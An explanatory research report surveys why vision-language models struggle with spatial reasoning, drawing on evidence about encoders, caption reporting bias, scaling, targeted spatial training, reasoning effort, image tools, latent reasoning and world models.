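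Open models show how much the design has changed since LLaVA-1.5, which Alam and colleagues used for their experiments.

| Model | What happens to the picture | Position code in the encoder | Position code in the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Resized to 336 × 336 pixels | Learned, one per patch | One line |
| InternVL3 | Up to 12 tiles of 448 × 448 pixels, plus a small copy | Learned, one per patch | One line |
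| Qwen2.5-VL | Keeps its proportions | Rotary, by row and column | Rotary, by time, row and column |
| Qwen3-VL | Keeps its proportions | Learned and rotary | Rotary, by time, row and column |

According to *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026), recent encoders have generally moved from learned position codes to rotary ones, because rotary codes are more accurate and work better with new picture sizes. The complaint about one-line codes therefore no longer applies to the Qwen models. An argument about CLIP also doesn't automatically apply to Kimi K3, whose developers train its encoder together with the language model, or to a recent Gemma model, which has no encoder.

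Much less is known about GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, whose weights are not public, but their behaviour offers some clues. In *Same Space or Not*, GPT-6 Astra Pro detected that two objects had traded places in 92% of the questions that tested this. A model that kept only a list of objects, without their positions, could not do this, so GPT-6 Astra Pro must retain some information about layout. Its failure to detect rotated objects could come from the encoder, but it could equally come from training data that rarely requires a model to judge rotation.

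The Gemma model without an encoder could help separate these explanations. If it made the same mistakes about flags and rotated furniture as models with a conventional encoder, the encoder could hardly be the main cause. If it avoided them despite similar training data, there would be much stronger evidence that the encoder causes them.

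## Do more data and larger models close the gap?

Training on more ordinary image captions does little to improve how models handle spatial relations or negation, because captions rarely mention them. Different data helps much more. Training on spatial questions has produced large gains, even for rooms absent from the training data, but much of the gain is limited to questions similar to those used in training. Larger models do better on some spatial tasks but not others. People use "scaling" to mean more captions, different data or larger models, so they can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

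### What people leave out of captions

Someone posting a photo of a crowd at a match is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to mention that 37 people are standing behind a field. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) calls this reporting bias and explains it with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, by which people say what is relevant and no more than necessary. The caption "A cat to the left of a dog" puts odd emphasis on the arrangement and leaves unclear whose left is meant. "There are no parrots" makes sense only if someone expected parrots.

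To measure the bias, they searched the captions in several training sets for words such as "right of", then read samples of 100 to see how often the words really described something in the picture ("right of way" doesn't). This gave rough estimates of how many captions contain each kind of information:

| Training data | Space | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B, captions from the web | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
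| COCO, descriptions by paid annotators | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5's training data | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo's training data | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

Even 0.1% of two billion captions is about two million examples. The low share matters more than the number of examples, because a model can match nearly every caption without learning the word, as with the mug under the table. Such words are also harder to learn than colours, because black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, but "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam".

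### More captions, larger models and other languages

If the captions leave something out, collecting more of them should not help much. Kamath and colleagues tested this on 32 CLIP-style models of different sizes, trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion captions. Each model had to choose the right caption for a picture. The table shows two of the models, and a version of the smaller one whose training data also included captions translated from other languages.

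| Model | Space | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (ViT-B/32) | 30.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 58.5% |
| Large (ViT-H/14) | 26.0% | 60.0% | 13.2% | 59.0% |
| Small, with translated captions | 27.4% | 23.3% | 15.5% | 51.5% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 11.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

Across all 32 models, more computation didn't reduce errors about space or time, and barely reduced those about negation. It helped with counting, which appears in the captions more often than the other three, but the trend suggests that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computation. The translated captions lowered three of the four scores, which is some evidence that speakers of other languages omit the same things, though it comes from a single model.

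CLIP's method of scoring captions handles spatial relations badly whatever the captions contain, so the flat result for spatial relations can't show whether the cause is missing data or a limit of the scoring method.

LLaVA-1.5 avoids that problem because it answers in text. When its language model grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters, its score on space rose from 37.6% to 61.7%, while its scores on counting and time rose by two points or less and its score on negation fell. Size therefore helped a lot with one of the four skills, which is more than the paper's title suggests.

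Other models had nearly solved the spatial test by 2024. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 98.5% and Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, scored 98.3%. Their developers haven't published the training data, so we don't know which change raised the scores, but Qwen2-VL-7B's result shows that a huge model wasn't necessary. Negation was still hard. The best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 64.7% on questions that people find trivial.

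### Asking for the missing facts

Captions don't have to omit these things. Kamath and colleagues had people describe the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions, and counted how many captions contained each kind of information:

| Instructions | Space | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO's | 8% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| LLaVA-1.5's | 17% | 38% | 3% | 0% |
| Molmo's | 21% | 43% | 12% | 1% |
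| Their own, asking for all four | 14% | 39% | 52% | 44% |

People writing captions mostly supply the information they are asked for. Requiring longer captions wasn't enough, because people wrote more of what they already tended to mention. Having a model write the captions doesn't remove the bias either. LLaVA-1.5's data includes many descriptions by GPT-4, which often mention left and right but sometimes reverse them.

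Kamath and colleagues could not afford to build a large training set with their instructions, so they mixed existing counting questions with LLaVA-1.5's ordinary data until 39% of the examples involved counting, the share their instructions had produced. Fine-tuning on 26,000 of these examples raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it only to 50.7%. The new mix therefore added nearly four points more than ordinary data did, but the model still miscounted almost half the time. A far larger set used from the start of training might help more, but they did not test that.

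### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's errors shrink as the model and its training data grow. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models from scratch on text and images together and fitted

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and A and B are constants. For models that take in image patches directly, without a separate encoder, the fit for captions gave E = 1.57, α = 0.311 and β = 0.339.

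Doubling the parameters multiplies the second term by 2^−0.311, or 0.81. Doubling the data multiplies the third by 2^−0.339, or 0.79. Suppose that the caption loss is 2.60 and that the two terms contribute equally to the 1.03 above the floor. Doubling both then gives

1.57 + 0.515 × 0.81 + 0.515 × 0.79 = 2.39

The loss falls by 8%, but training takes about four times as much computation, because computation is roughly proportional to N × D. Another fourfold increase would bring the loss to about 2.23, a smaller improvement that requires much more additional computation.

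The formula describes the average over every word in a caption. If spatial words appear in one caption in a thousand, even learning them perfectly would barely change that average, so a model could follow the predicted curve without ever learning them.

Liew and colleagues compared mixing images into training early and late, and also found that lower loss did not always bring more skill. In their models with 300 million parameters, introducing images later cut caption loss from 1.15 to 1.05. The score on MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about pictures, rose from 67.0% to 68.8%, but the score on GQA fell from 41.0% to 39.7%. With a billion parameters, a similar change moved both scores by less than half a point. The larger model predicted both text and captions better than the smaller one, and scored 3.6 points higher on MME. Answering questions takes language as well as vision, which may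 be why improving one at the expense of the other didn't help.

Their fits also show that one kind of data substitutes poorly for another. For predicting captions, a token of plain text was worth about 1% of a caption token, and a token from web pages that mix text and pictures was worth about 18%.

Training on images may improve a model's spatial reasoning in text. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 250 billion tokens of text, with or without another 75 billion tokens of image data. The models trained with images did better on the text versions of SpatialEval's maze and map tasks. Their advantage was marginal at the smallest size and grew with model size, up to the largest models, which used 3 billion parameters at a time. The models trained with images also had 30% more training in total, but their average score on 16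 text tests hardly changed, so the extra training alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

### Where size helps

*SPINBENCH* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 models on 51 tasks about rotation, movement and changes of viewpoint. Accuracy rose smoothly with model size on some tasks, while other abilities appeared only in larger models. People scored 91.2%, and the tasks that took them longer also tended to be harder for the models. This fits the view that the gap is an ordinary one and that models learn the easy tasks first. However, *SURDS* (2024), a test of driving scenes, found no reliable link between model size and spatial skill, and some larger models did worse than smaller ones.

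In comparisons like these, the models differ in data and design as well as size. *Internalizing Multi-View Geometry for Spatial Intelligence* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it tests two models from the same family. Qwen3.5-4B averaged 50.6% on four spatial tests and Qwen3.5-9B averaged 54.2%. Fine-tuning on spatial questions raised the smaller model to 62.7% and the larger one to 62.3%. Fine-tuning the smaller model therefore improved the score about three times as much as switching to a model about twice its size, and after both were fine-tuned, the larger model no longer scored higher.

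### Eight million spatial questions

Cai and colleagues went furthest in testing what different data can do. They collected 4 million existing questions and answers, most of them spatial, and generated another 4.5 million from annotated three-dimensional scenes. Many of the new ones were about changes of viewpoint, which earlier collections had neglected. The team deliberately left the architecture of the models alone, so any improvement had to come from the training. The results for InternVL3-8B were:

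| Test | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindCube | 41.5% | 85.7% | 94.5% |
| VSI-Bench | 42.1% | 68.8% | 79.2% |
| ViewSpatial | 38.7% | 54.7% | not reported |
| MMSI-Bench | 28.0% | 43.3% | 97.2% |
| 3DSR | 44.3% | 55.5% | 95.7% |
| BLINK | 53.5% | 63.9% | 95.7% |
| SITE | 41.1% | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| EmbSpatial | 76.3% | 72.0% | 90.3% |

The two largest gains were on tests whose questions closely resemble some in the training data, which included MindCube's own training questions. On MMSI-Bench, whose questions researchers wrote by hand, the model improved by 15 points but was still 54 points behind people. Qwen3-VL-8B got worse on three of the eight tests after the same training.

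Model size affected some of these gains. The 2-billion-parameter version of InternVL3 gained only 4 points on MindCube from the same training that gave the larger version 44 points. Cai and colleagues suspect the small model lacks the capacity to learn changes of viewpoint. But the small model gained more than the large one on ViewSpatial, which also tests viewpoints, so capacity can't be the whole explanation.

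The gains shrank as the data grew, and Cai and colleagues concluded that data alone is unlikely to bring models to human level. But shrinking gains don't prove that performance has a ceiling. If the errors followed a law like Shukor and colleagues' formula, each doubling of the data would remove about a fifth of the errors above a floor that more data can't lower, so the third doubling would bring only about 60% of the improvement of the first. Whether more data could close the gap depends on how high that floor is, which can't be determined just from the fact that the curve is flattening.

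Some checks suggest that the model learned more than shortcuts. When the researchers moved the right answer through every position in the list of options and required the model to find it each time, its MindCube score fell from 85.6% to 75.6%, while that of an earlier model fine-tuned for MindCube fell from 51.7% to 23.1%. The new model also did better with 32 frames per video, although it had trained on at most 16. A model trained only to match a first-person view with an outside view of the same scene also improved at finding paths through mazes. This last result is encouraging, but the researchers picked it out as a striking case, so it may not be typical.

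### How far does targeted training carry over?

The easiest test of whether training generalizes is the same task in new places. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 700 questions from *Same Space or Not* and tested it on 201 questions from rooms it had not seen. Accuracy rose from 21.9% to 33.3% when the training examples gave only the answer, and to 41.8% when they also explained what had changed. Always choosing the most common answer letter would have scored 29.4%.

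Nearly all the extra benefit from explanations came from rotated objects, where accuracy rose from 23.9% before training to 58.2%, far above GPT-6 Astra Pro's score on the full set of rotations. Fine-tuning left the small model's vision encoder unchanged, so the encoder must already have captured something useful about orientation, unless the model learned to recognise the test's decoys instead. The model's skill is also fragile. When the researchers rearranged the four views, it found the odd one in every arrangement for only 11.9% of the questions.

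A skill learned on one question can fail to transfer even to another question about the same picture. A model that had learned to count BedBench's coloured blocks still couldn't reliably name the most common colour. Fu and colleagues also found that gains fade on other tests. Their training questions came partly from the same sources as MindCube and SPAR-Bench, but not from those of BLINK or ViewSpatial.

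| Model | MindCube | SPAR-Bench | BLINK | ViewSpatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 46.3% | 46.2% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Fine-tuned on worked answers | 72.8% | 64.9% | 68.8% | 44.6% |
| Trained with rewards for right answers | 76.8% | 67.5% | 68.3% | 47.8% |
| S-MIND, with geometry training as well | 88.0% | 71.0% | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.2% | 70.2% | 83.0% | 57.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning added 26 points on MindCube and almost nothing on BLINK. A probe suggests that the model got better at answering the questions without forming much of a combined picture of a room from its separate views. Before fine-tuning, the probe could recover the positions of 60.6% of the points in the first view of a room, but only 11.2% of those in the other views, which it could place only if the model had related the views to one another. Fine-tuning raised the 11.2% to just 14.2%.

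Fu and colleagues' method, S-MIND, adds a few tokens after the pictures and trains them to encode the three-dimensional positions of each camera and everything the patches show. The same probe then recovered 65.1% of the points in the other pictures, and performance also improved on BLINK and ViewSpatial. Without the extra tokens, the model's score drops by only 2.4 points on average, so it keeps most of the benefit. The network could therefore learn to combine views, but training on answers alone had provided little signal for doing so.

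Models with special spatial training did poorly on SpaceCast-Bench, a new test from Zhejiang University. The model sees a real room, is told of a change, such as moving the bed or turning the whole layout, and answers questions about the result without seeing it. According to Leiphone's *VLM 在预测性空间推理上的缺口还有多大？*, a Chinese news report from November 2026, people scored 87.2% and the best of 21 models scored 58.0%. The six models with special spatial training scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, where guessing would give 25.9%, and every general model did better.

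One of the six, SenseNova-SI-1.2, belongs to the family that Cai and colleagues trained on their millions of questions. It scored 16.1% when the whole room turned, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 69.4%. On questions about objects that move together, such as a cup on a book, it scored 13.4%, while the general model Qwen3.7-Plus scored 80.4%. Such low scores suggest something systematic went wrong, perhaps because narrow training had made the model worse at handling unfamiliar instructions.

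The result shows that high scores on the established spatial tests are a poor guide to performance on a new one. It doesn't show that spatial training is useless. Some of the specialists are small (Cambrian-S has 7 billion parameters), and a fair test would compare each one with the model it started from. The general models may also have had plenty of spatial training that their developers haven't disclosed.

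### Was "Scaling and Beyond" right?

In April 2025, *Scaling and Beyond* (Zhang, Li and colleagues) argued that spatial reasoning would not emerge just from scaling existing architectures and training methods. The paper attributed the problem to nearly every stage of model development. Captions rarely mention spatial relations and hardly ever describe rotations. Positional encodings and connectors can lose an image's layout. Most models also learn only by predicting text, which doesn't directly reward getting the layout right.

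In their own experiment, they asked Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5 to describe a path through a maze and then to plan one. Neither model managed either task, though the newer Qwen2-VL came closer. With extra landmarks and step-by-step reasoning, it produced a path that looked sensible but ignored the maze's black boundary. A test of two models on two tasks can't show how performance changes with scale.

Later work supports the argument about data. Kamath and colleagues found that some skills barely improved with more captions, and Cai and colleagues got large gains by changing the questions. S-MIND supports the argument about the training objective, since training directly on geometry produced gains that training on answers had not. The case for new architectures looks weaker, because both gains came from models whose basic design was unchanged.

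The paper also distinguished knowing where things are from working out how they would look after a movement or from another viewpoint, and predicted that the second would be harder. GPT-6 Astra Pro's results on *Same Space or Not* fit this prediction well, since the model detects swapped objects far more often than rotated ones. But not every change of viewpoint is hard for current models. In Fu and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 98.5% of MindCube's rotation questions and only 57.0% of ViewSpatial's questions.

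The main claim is hard to test on the leading models because their developers don't say what they changed, and a "new recipe" could mean anything from a better mix of captions to a different kind of network. A company could settle much of this by training models of two sizes on both its old and its new data, then publishing all four scores on a test that none of the models was trained for.

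## Do longer reasoning, image tools and drawing help?

Longer reasoning and image tools both help a trained model answer questions about pictures, but neither has brought a model up to human performance. Longer written reasoning helps less with pictures than with text. Tools that crop and enlarge images help more, mainly when the model has missed something small or brief, but they barely help it judge depth. Some newer models draw their intermediate steps, or reason in internal states that represent positions and directions. They do better than the models they were built from or compared with, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from reasoning without words.

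### Longer written reasoning

Users can usually set a model's reasoning effort, which roughly determines how many reasoning tokens it writes before it answers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues found that extra effort helped far less with visual perception than with text. Guo and colleagues measured the effect on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, comparing each model's lowest setting with its highest:

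| Area | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and cause | +8.2 | +6.7 | +0.7 |
| Space and physics | +12.5 | +9.1 | +5.7 |
| Social understanding | +15.5 | +0.9 | +3.6 |
| Patterns and context | +7.8 | +4.9 | −1.0 |

Over all 522 questions, the gain is about 11 points for GPT-6 Astra, 6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models did best at their highest setting in only five of the twelve cases.

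On questions about what happened before the picture was taken, GPT-6 Astra's score fell 14 points between two of its higher reasoning settings, from 32 right answers out of 50 to 25. With so few questions and only one attempt at each, the drop could easily be chance rather than a sign that longer reasoning led the model away from right answers. At the highest setting, the score rose back to 28.

A clearer sign that longer reasoning has limits comes from 27 questions about what a person or object can reach. GPT-6 Astra got 22% right at both its lowest and highest reasoning settings, while Claude Opus 5.5 got 59% at both. GPT-6 Astra couldn't close that gap by writing more.

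### Why text can't repair a misread picture

One question in the test shows horses pulling a plough and asks whether the chains between them are carrying its weight. The chains are taut, so the answer is yes. Elorian reports that GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 answered on all three attempts that the chains hang slack. A model that misreads the image this way will reach the wrong answer even if its logic is sound.

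A simple calculation shows why reasoning helps less with pictures. Suppose that a model reads 60% of pictures correctly and reasons correctly from 80% of those readings. Ignoring lucky guesses, it scores

0.60 × 0.80 = 48%

and perfect reasoning would raise that to 60%. If the model reads 99% of typed questions correctly, the same improvement in reasoning raises its score from 79% to 99%.

Whether more text can correct a misreading depends on where the fault lies. The model writes its reasoning from the visual tokens, the question and what it already knows. Taking the question and the general knowledge as given, information theory sets a limit:

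I(scene; text) ≤ I(scene; visual tokens)

Here I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Longer reasoning can therefore help when the model has overlooked a detail, as long as it doesn't just rely on its first description. It can't help when the encoder has lost the detail.

Written reasoning can also look more useful than it is. Lee (2026), in *The Illusion of Test-Time Reasoning in Multimodal Retrieval*, tested five open models that write out their reasoning before turning an image, video or text into a list of numbers for search. Removing the reasoning made the models only slightly worse, and replacing it with a short text worked better than keeping it. Lee concludes that most of the benefit comes from how developers train these models. Search is a different task from answering questions, but when any model gets new training along with a new way of reasoning, its gains may also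 come from the training.

### Cropping, zooming and measuring

A model with image tools can look at the picture again. It writes a command, such as one to crop the top left corner and enlarge it four times. The harness runs the command and sends the new picture back through the encoder. The model then either answers or looks at something else.

Guo and colleagues describe how GPT-6 Astra used this loop on a 20-minute film, in which a man approaches a couple at a theatre. The question was what he had noticed. Without tools, the model answered that the woman was peering at him through opera glasses. With tools, it went through these steps:

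1. It took one frame from every ten seconds of the first five minutes and arranged them on a single sheet, with the time printed on each.
2. It found the theatre scene at around 205 seconds.
3. It extracted two frames per second from eight seconds of the scene, and enlarged a later frame to three times its size.
4. It saw that the woman had dropped her handkerchief, wrote that answer, and then checked it against another half minute of frames.

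The tools helped in two ways. First, the model could look between the frames it already had. With a limit of 500 frames, a 20-minute film yields only one every 2.4 seconds. Second, the model could enlarge a frame, which adds no detail but spreads the existing detail over more patches. An object 8 pixels wide fits inside a single 14-pixel patch. Enlarged to four times its width, it is 32 pixels wide and covers the area of about five patches, so the encoder has much more capacity to represent it.

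Guo and colleagues ran four models with tools on 388 of their questions. Two used Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for coding agents, and two used Codex, OpenAI's equivalent.

| Model | Harness | Without tools | With tools | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 30.8% | 51.3% | 72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 41.2% | 57.7% | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 28.4% | 35.8% | 18 |
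| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 54.4% | 59.3% | 14 |

These are large gains for the Claude models, but the models also looked at the images far more and used 12 to 14 times as many reasoning tokens as for a single answer. The best result is still more than 30 points below the human score on the full test.

With tools, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 53 questions it had got wrong without them, but it also got 28 wrong that it had previously got right. Some of these changes would occur even if it answered every question twice without tools, because its answers vary between attempts.

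### The error that zooming doesn't fix

Across the four models, tools reduced most kinds of error by between a fifth and a third:

| Cause of the error | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the decisive cue | 154 | 110 |
| Misidentified an object, person or role | 181 | 147 |
| Misjudged size, distance or fit | 137 | 105 |
| Misread which way something faces | 117 | 93 |
| Misread motion or the order of events | 83 | 52 |
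| Took a flat overlap for alignment in space | 102 | 101 |

The last row is the exception. Tools did correct about a quarter of the original overlap errors, but roughly as many new ones appeared.

One of the new questions is where a light bulb hanging above a bald man with red glasses would land, relative to his body, if it fell. The answer is behind him, because the bulb isn't lighting his face. Claude Opus 5 answered correctly on all three attempts without tools. With tools, it enlarged the bulb, the head and the glasses, calculated the bulb's centre from pixel brightness, and drew a vertical line down from that point. The line ran through the man's head, so the model answered that the bulb would land on his head.

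The model's reasoning had included the right answer, that a bulb half a metre behind the man would fall past the back of his head, but the model rejected it because it misread the light on his forehead.

Guo and colleagues attribute such errors to lost depth, which zooming into a flat image can't recover. But the lighting still indicated some of the depth here, and the same model had used the picture successfully before it started measuring. The model needed either a tool that measured the right thing or to rely on the lighting instead of the line.

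Cropping can help a model estimate distances when it identifies the right objects to compare. Liang, Guo and colleagues, in *Enhancing Spatial Reasoning Through Visual and Textual Thinking*, trained a model to mark useful regions on an 8 by 8 grid, including objects not named in the question. The model then receives each region as a separate image and reasons in text. When asked for the vertical distance between a spire and a car, it also marks the building, estimates that it is about four storeys high, and multiplies by 9.84 feet per storey to get 39.36 feet. This method is too rough to justify two decimal places. The scoring accepts any answer between half and twice the true distance, which is about the accuracy one could expect from counting storeys.

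### More looking doesn't mean better answers

It seems fairest to judge image tools on tasks where a person would also want tools, such as a ruler or magnifying glass. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) does this with 161 tasks about scientific images. Every model can run code and inspect the image, and gets credit for a task only if it answers correctly all three times.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, or 103 tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 101, or 63%, getting each right three times in a row. It failed about a quarter of the tasks on all three attempts. If its attempts were independent, it would need to succeed on 86% of single attempts to get 63% of tasks right three times in a row (0.86³ ≈ 0.63), and it would almost never fail the same task three times. Its errors are therefore mostly not slips that another look would catch.

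The models vary widely in how much they use tools to examine images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59%, but Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls. The cost per task ranged from $0.02 to $1.77.

Three models took different approaches to a task that asks for the weight of a faint spot, labelled 22, in an image from gel electrophoresis, a technique that separates proteins by weight. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and gave the right range of 40 to 50 kilodaltons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the reference bands, calculated that the spot lay at about 48.7 kilodaltons, and gave the same range after 18 turns. Grok 4.7, from SpaceXAI, took 27 turns and looked at 20 versions of the image, but answered 50 to 70. It seems to have measured the position of the printed "22" and its arrow instead of the spot, so, as with the light bulb, careful measurement made an error of perception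 look like a sound result.

An earlier Scale AI test gave similar results for 2025 models. OpenAI's o3 made 16,116 tool calls but scored lower than GPT-5, which made 10,212. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better without tools.

### Two scores for the same games

A harness can also help without showing the model anything new. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games in one setup and 99.9% in another, and the setups differed mainly in what the model could remember.

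ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the model's own notes. The other preserves its hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations, so that the model can build on earlier work. The headline scores also come from different effort settings, so the full set makes a better comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Earlier work preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
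| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When the model could keep its earlier work, reasoning effort hardly affected its score. It scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off. Since there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve in that setting, much of the benefit probably comes from keeping a record of earlier moves and their results. Keeping earlier work also made the model cheaper to run, because it didn't have to work things out again.

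OpenAI quotes the higher score in its announcement of the model. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role, because the harness contains no rules or solutions for the games. It only lets the model remember what it has done, as a person would. The lower score still indicates how well the model chooses what to write down.

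Neither score is strong evidence about how well a model sees. ARC Prize doesn't specify in its report how the game screens reach the model, but in Astra's notes colours appear as numbers, such as 8 or 10, and places as coordinates, such as (39,4). This suggests that it receives each screen as a grid of numbers. People played the same games by looking at coloured pictures. If the model got numbers, it never had to judge where one shape ends and another begins, or how far away anything is.

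GPT-6 Astra, however, has identified an image from its colour values alone, without a vision encoder. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) saved a small image of a playing card as a text file of 45,000 colour values, with nothing to show how wide the image was. They told the model to read the file without using any other tools. It correctly guessed that the file showed a playing card, probably the jack of spades. It was also right when they changed the width to an unusual number of pixels. The test used only one card, in a standard design that was very likely in Astra's training data, so the model may have recognised a familiar pattern.

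### Drawing the steps

A person stuck on the tangled lines might go over the cup's line with a red pen. A model that can generate images could similarly redraw the picture with the first stretch in red, look at the result and continue from there. Each drawing would record the progress so far, so the model wouldn't need to describe the curve in words.

*Pixel is All You Need* (Wen, 2026) found that existing image and video generators don't yet reason by drawing, at least about text. When asked to solve a problem written in an image, they succeeded only if a text model or a rewritten prompt had already supplied the answer. The drawing component only rendered that answer, and further training did little to change this. So when a commercial model draws a helpful diagram before answering, the diagram may illustrate a conclusion that the model reached in text.

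Wen trained models from scratch without text to find out whether images themselves were the problem. The models received each question as an image. Those that generated a series of images, writing out their working and then the answer, did substantially better than those that had to give the answer in a single image. Their performance also improved predictably with size, as it does for language models.

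This shows that a model can reason on a canvas, but not that drawing works better than words. The comparison was with no intermediate steps, and much of what these models draw is writing. A more direct test would use tangled lines, with one model tracing them in red and another listing coordinates.

### Reasoning in internal visual states

Drawing a whole picture at every step takes a lot of compute, and most of the picture doesn't change. Latent reasoning uses less compute by letting the model reason with internal numbers that never become words or pixels. A language model normally turns its internal state into a word at each step and feeds only that word back in as input. In latent reasoning, it feeds back the internal state itself.

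Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoAnchor*, built a model that mixes such states with ordinary text. It has three kinds, for the position of an object, the direction from one object to another, and the overall shape of the scene. To make a position state stand for a real position, they average its L lists of numbers and convert the average into three coordinates:

p = W (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L) / L

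Training adjusts the model and the weights W to bring p closer to the object's true position. For direction states, it reduces the angle between the predicted and true directions. It also trains the whole-scene states to match the output of VGGT, a separate network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes. A later training stage removes these targets so that the model can adapt the states to the questions.

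The model is small, with 2 billion parameters, but scored a strong 68.4% on SPAR-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning. Li and colleagues report that it beat the model they started from by 21.2%, and that it gained 10.7% on ViewSpatial, which wasn't part of its training.

But its training also included many examples about where objects are in three dimensions, so some of the gain may come from those examples rather than the states. Similarly, most of the benefit of Lee's search models seems to come from their training. A fair test of the states would be to train another copy of the model on the same examples and have it write the positions as text.

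### Are words the weak point?

Elorian attributes the visual gap to the field's focus on text. It argues that researchers have worked mostly on code, mathematics, books and exam questions, and that most tests with pictures are also text-oriented. As a result, it says, models lack the basic skills to work "natively" on visual tasks. Elorian develops its own models, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis.

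*Why VLMs still can't reason about 3D space*, a researcher's blog post, argues that thinking in text "actively hurts" spatial reasoning because putting a scene into words loses its geometry. Li and colleagues give much the same reason for using internal states.

Taken literally, this doesn't fit the results on reasoning effort. Writing in text does help with spatial questions, though not enough. When GPT-6 Astra wrote more, it gained 12.5 points on space and physics, more than on patterns or on time and cause.

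Words are sometimes precise enough for the task. A model that had seen the chains or the flag correctly could have described them with ordinary words such as "taut" and "towards the camera". With the light bulb, the model recorded positions to a fraction of a pixel but was wrong about depth, which it had never measured. In these cases the error arises before the model puts anything into words, or in how it uses its visual tokens, so a model that reasoned in pictures would start from the same misreading.

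The argument is more convincing for tasks whose steps are hard to put into words, such as following a line or mentally rotating a shape. It is also plausible that the problem with words comes from training that rewards only text prediction. In that case, having the model reason in something other than words when it answers would help little, because it would not change what the model learned.

### Does a model with tools close the gap?

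The extra steps don't matter to someone who only wants to know the molecular weight of a spot on a gel, but they do when time is short. A driver judges at a glance whether the car fits between two others, and a model that needed 72 rounds of cropping to do the same would be too slow.

Tools also differ in what they add. A crop returns part of the same picture, so the model still has to interpret it. A depth sensor supplies the distances, so a robot's success with one wouldn't show that its model can judge depth from a photograph, as people can.

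If the gap is an ordinary one, later models should need such help less and less. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, tools removed about the same share of errors for the stronger model in each harness as for the weaker one: 30% for Claude Opus 5 and 28% for Claude Fable 5.1, and about 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11% for GPT-6 Astra. The stronger models gained fewer points, but they also had fewer errors to correct.

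## Does spatial understanding require learning from video and action?

Learning from video and robot actions helps models recognise movement and control robots, but nobody has shown that spatial understanding requires it. World models, which predict how a scene will change, can plan simple movements for a robot arm without having learned from captions. General language models can now steer robots too, though they still fail at chores such as loading a washing machine. No published study seems to compare the newest world models with the best vision-language models on the same spatial questions.

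### Why LeCun and Li think words aren't enough

Yann LeCun argues that large language models are useful and handle symbols well, but won't lead to real intelligence. He told a conference in July that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, proposes instead that AI "learn to understand the world and learn to act largely by observation".

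Pascale Fung, who co-founded AMI Labs with LeCun, made the argument more fully in a July talk, which appears in Chinese in 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. She argued that language models can't predict the effects of real forces because they learn about the world second-hand, from descriptions, and that their training rewards fluent text rather than causal reasoning. She also said that a robot may crash into something if it acts on an invented fact that a reader could ignore.

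The comparison with a child is weaker than it sounds. A child awake for 12 hours a day has watched the world for about 17,500 hours by age four. V-JEPA 2, the model in the paper LeCun co-wrote, learned from more than a million hours of video, over 50 times as much, and still often fails to pick up a box. The amount of watching therefore can't be the main difference. A child also touches things, moves around and chooses where to look, which supports the argument about action more than the one about video.

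Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher and co-founder of World Labs, also thinks language is the wrong foundation. In a June essay, translated in 钛媒体's *李飞飞万字长文刷屏*, she writes that the world isn't made of language. Language models learn the statistical patterns of text, while world models have to learn the patterns of space and time, such as how light falls on a surface or how an object responds to a force.

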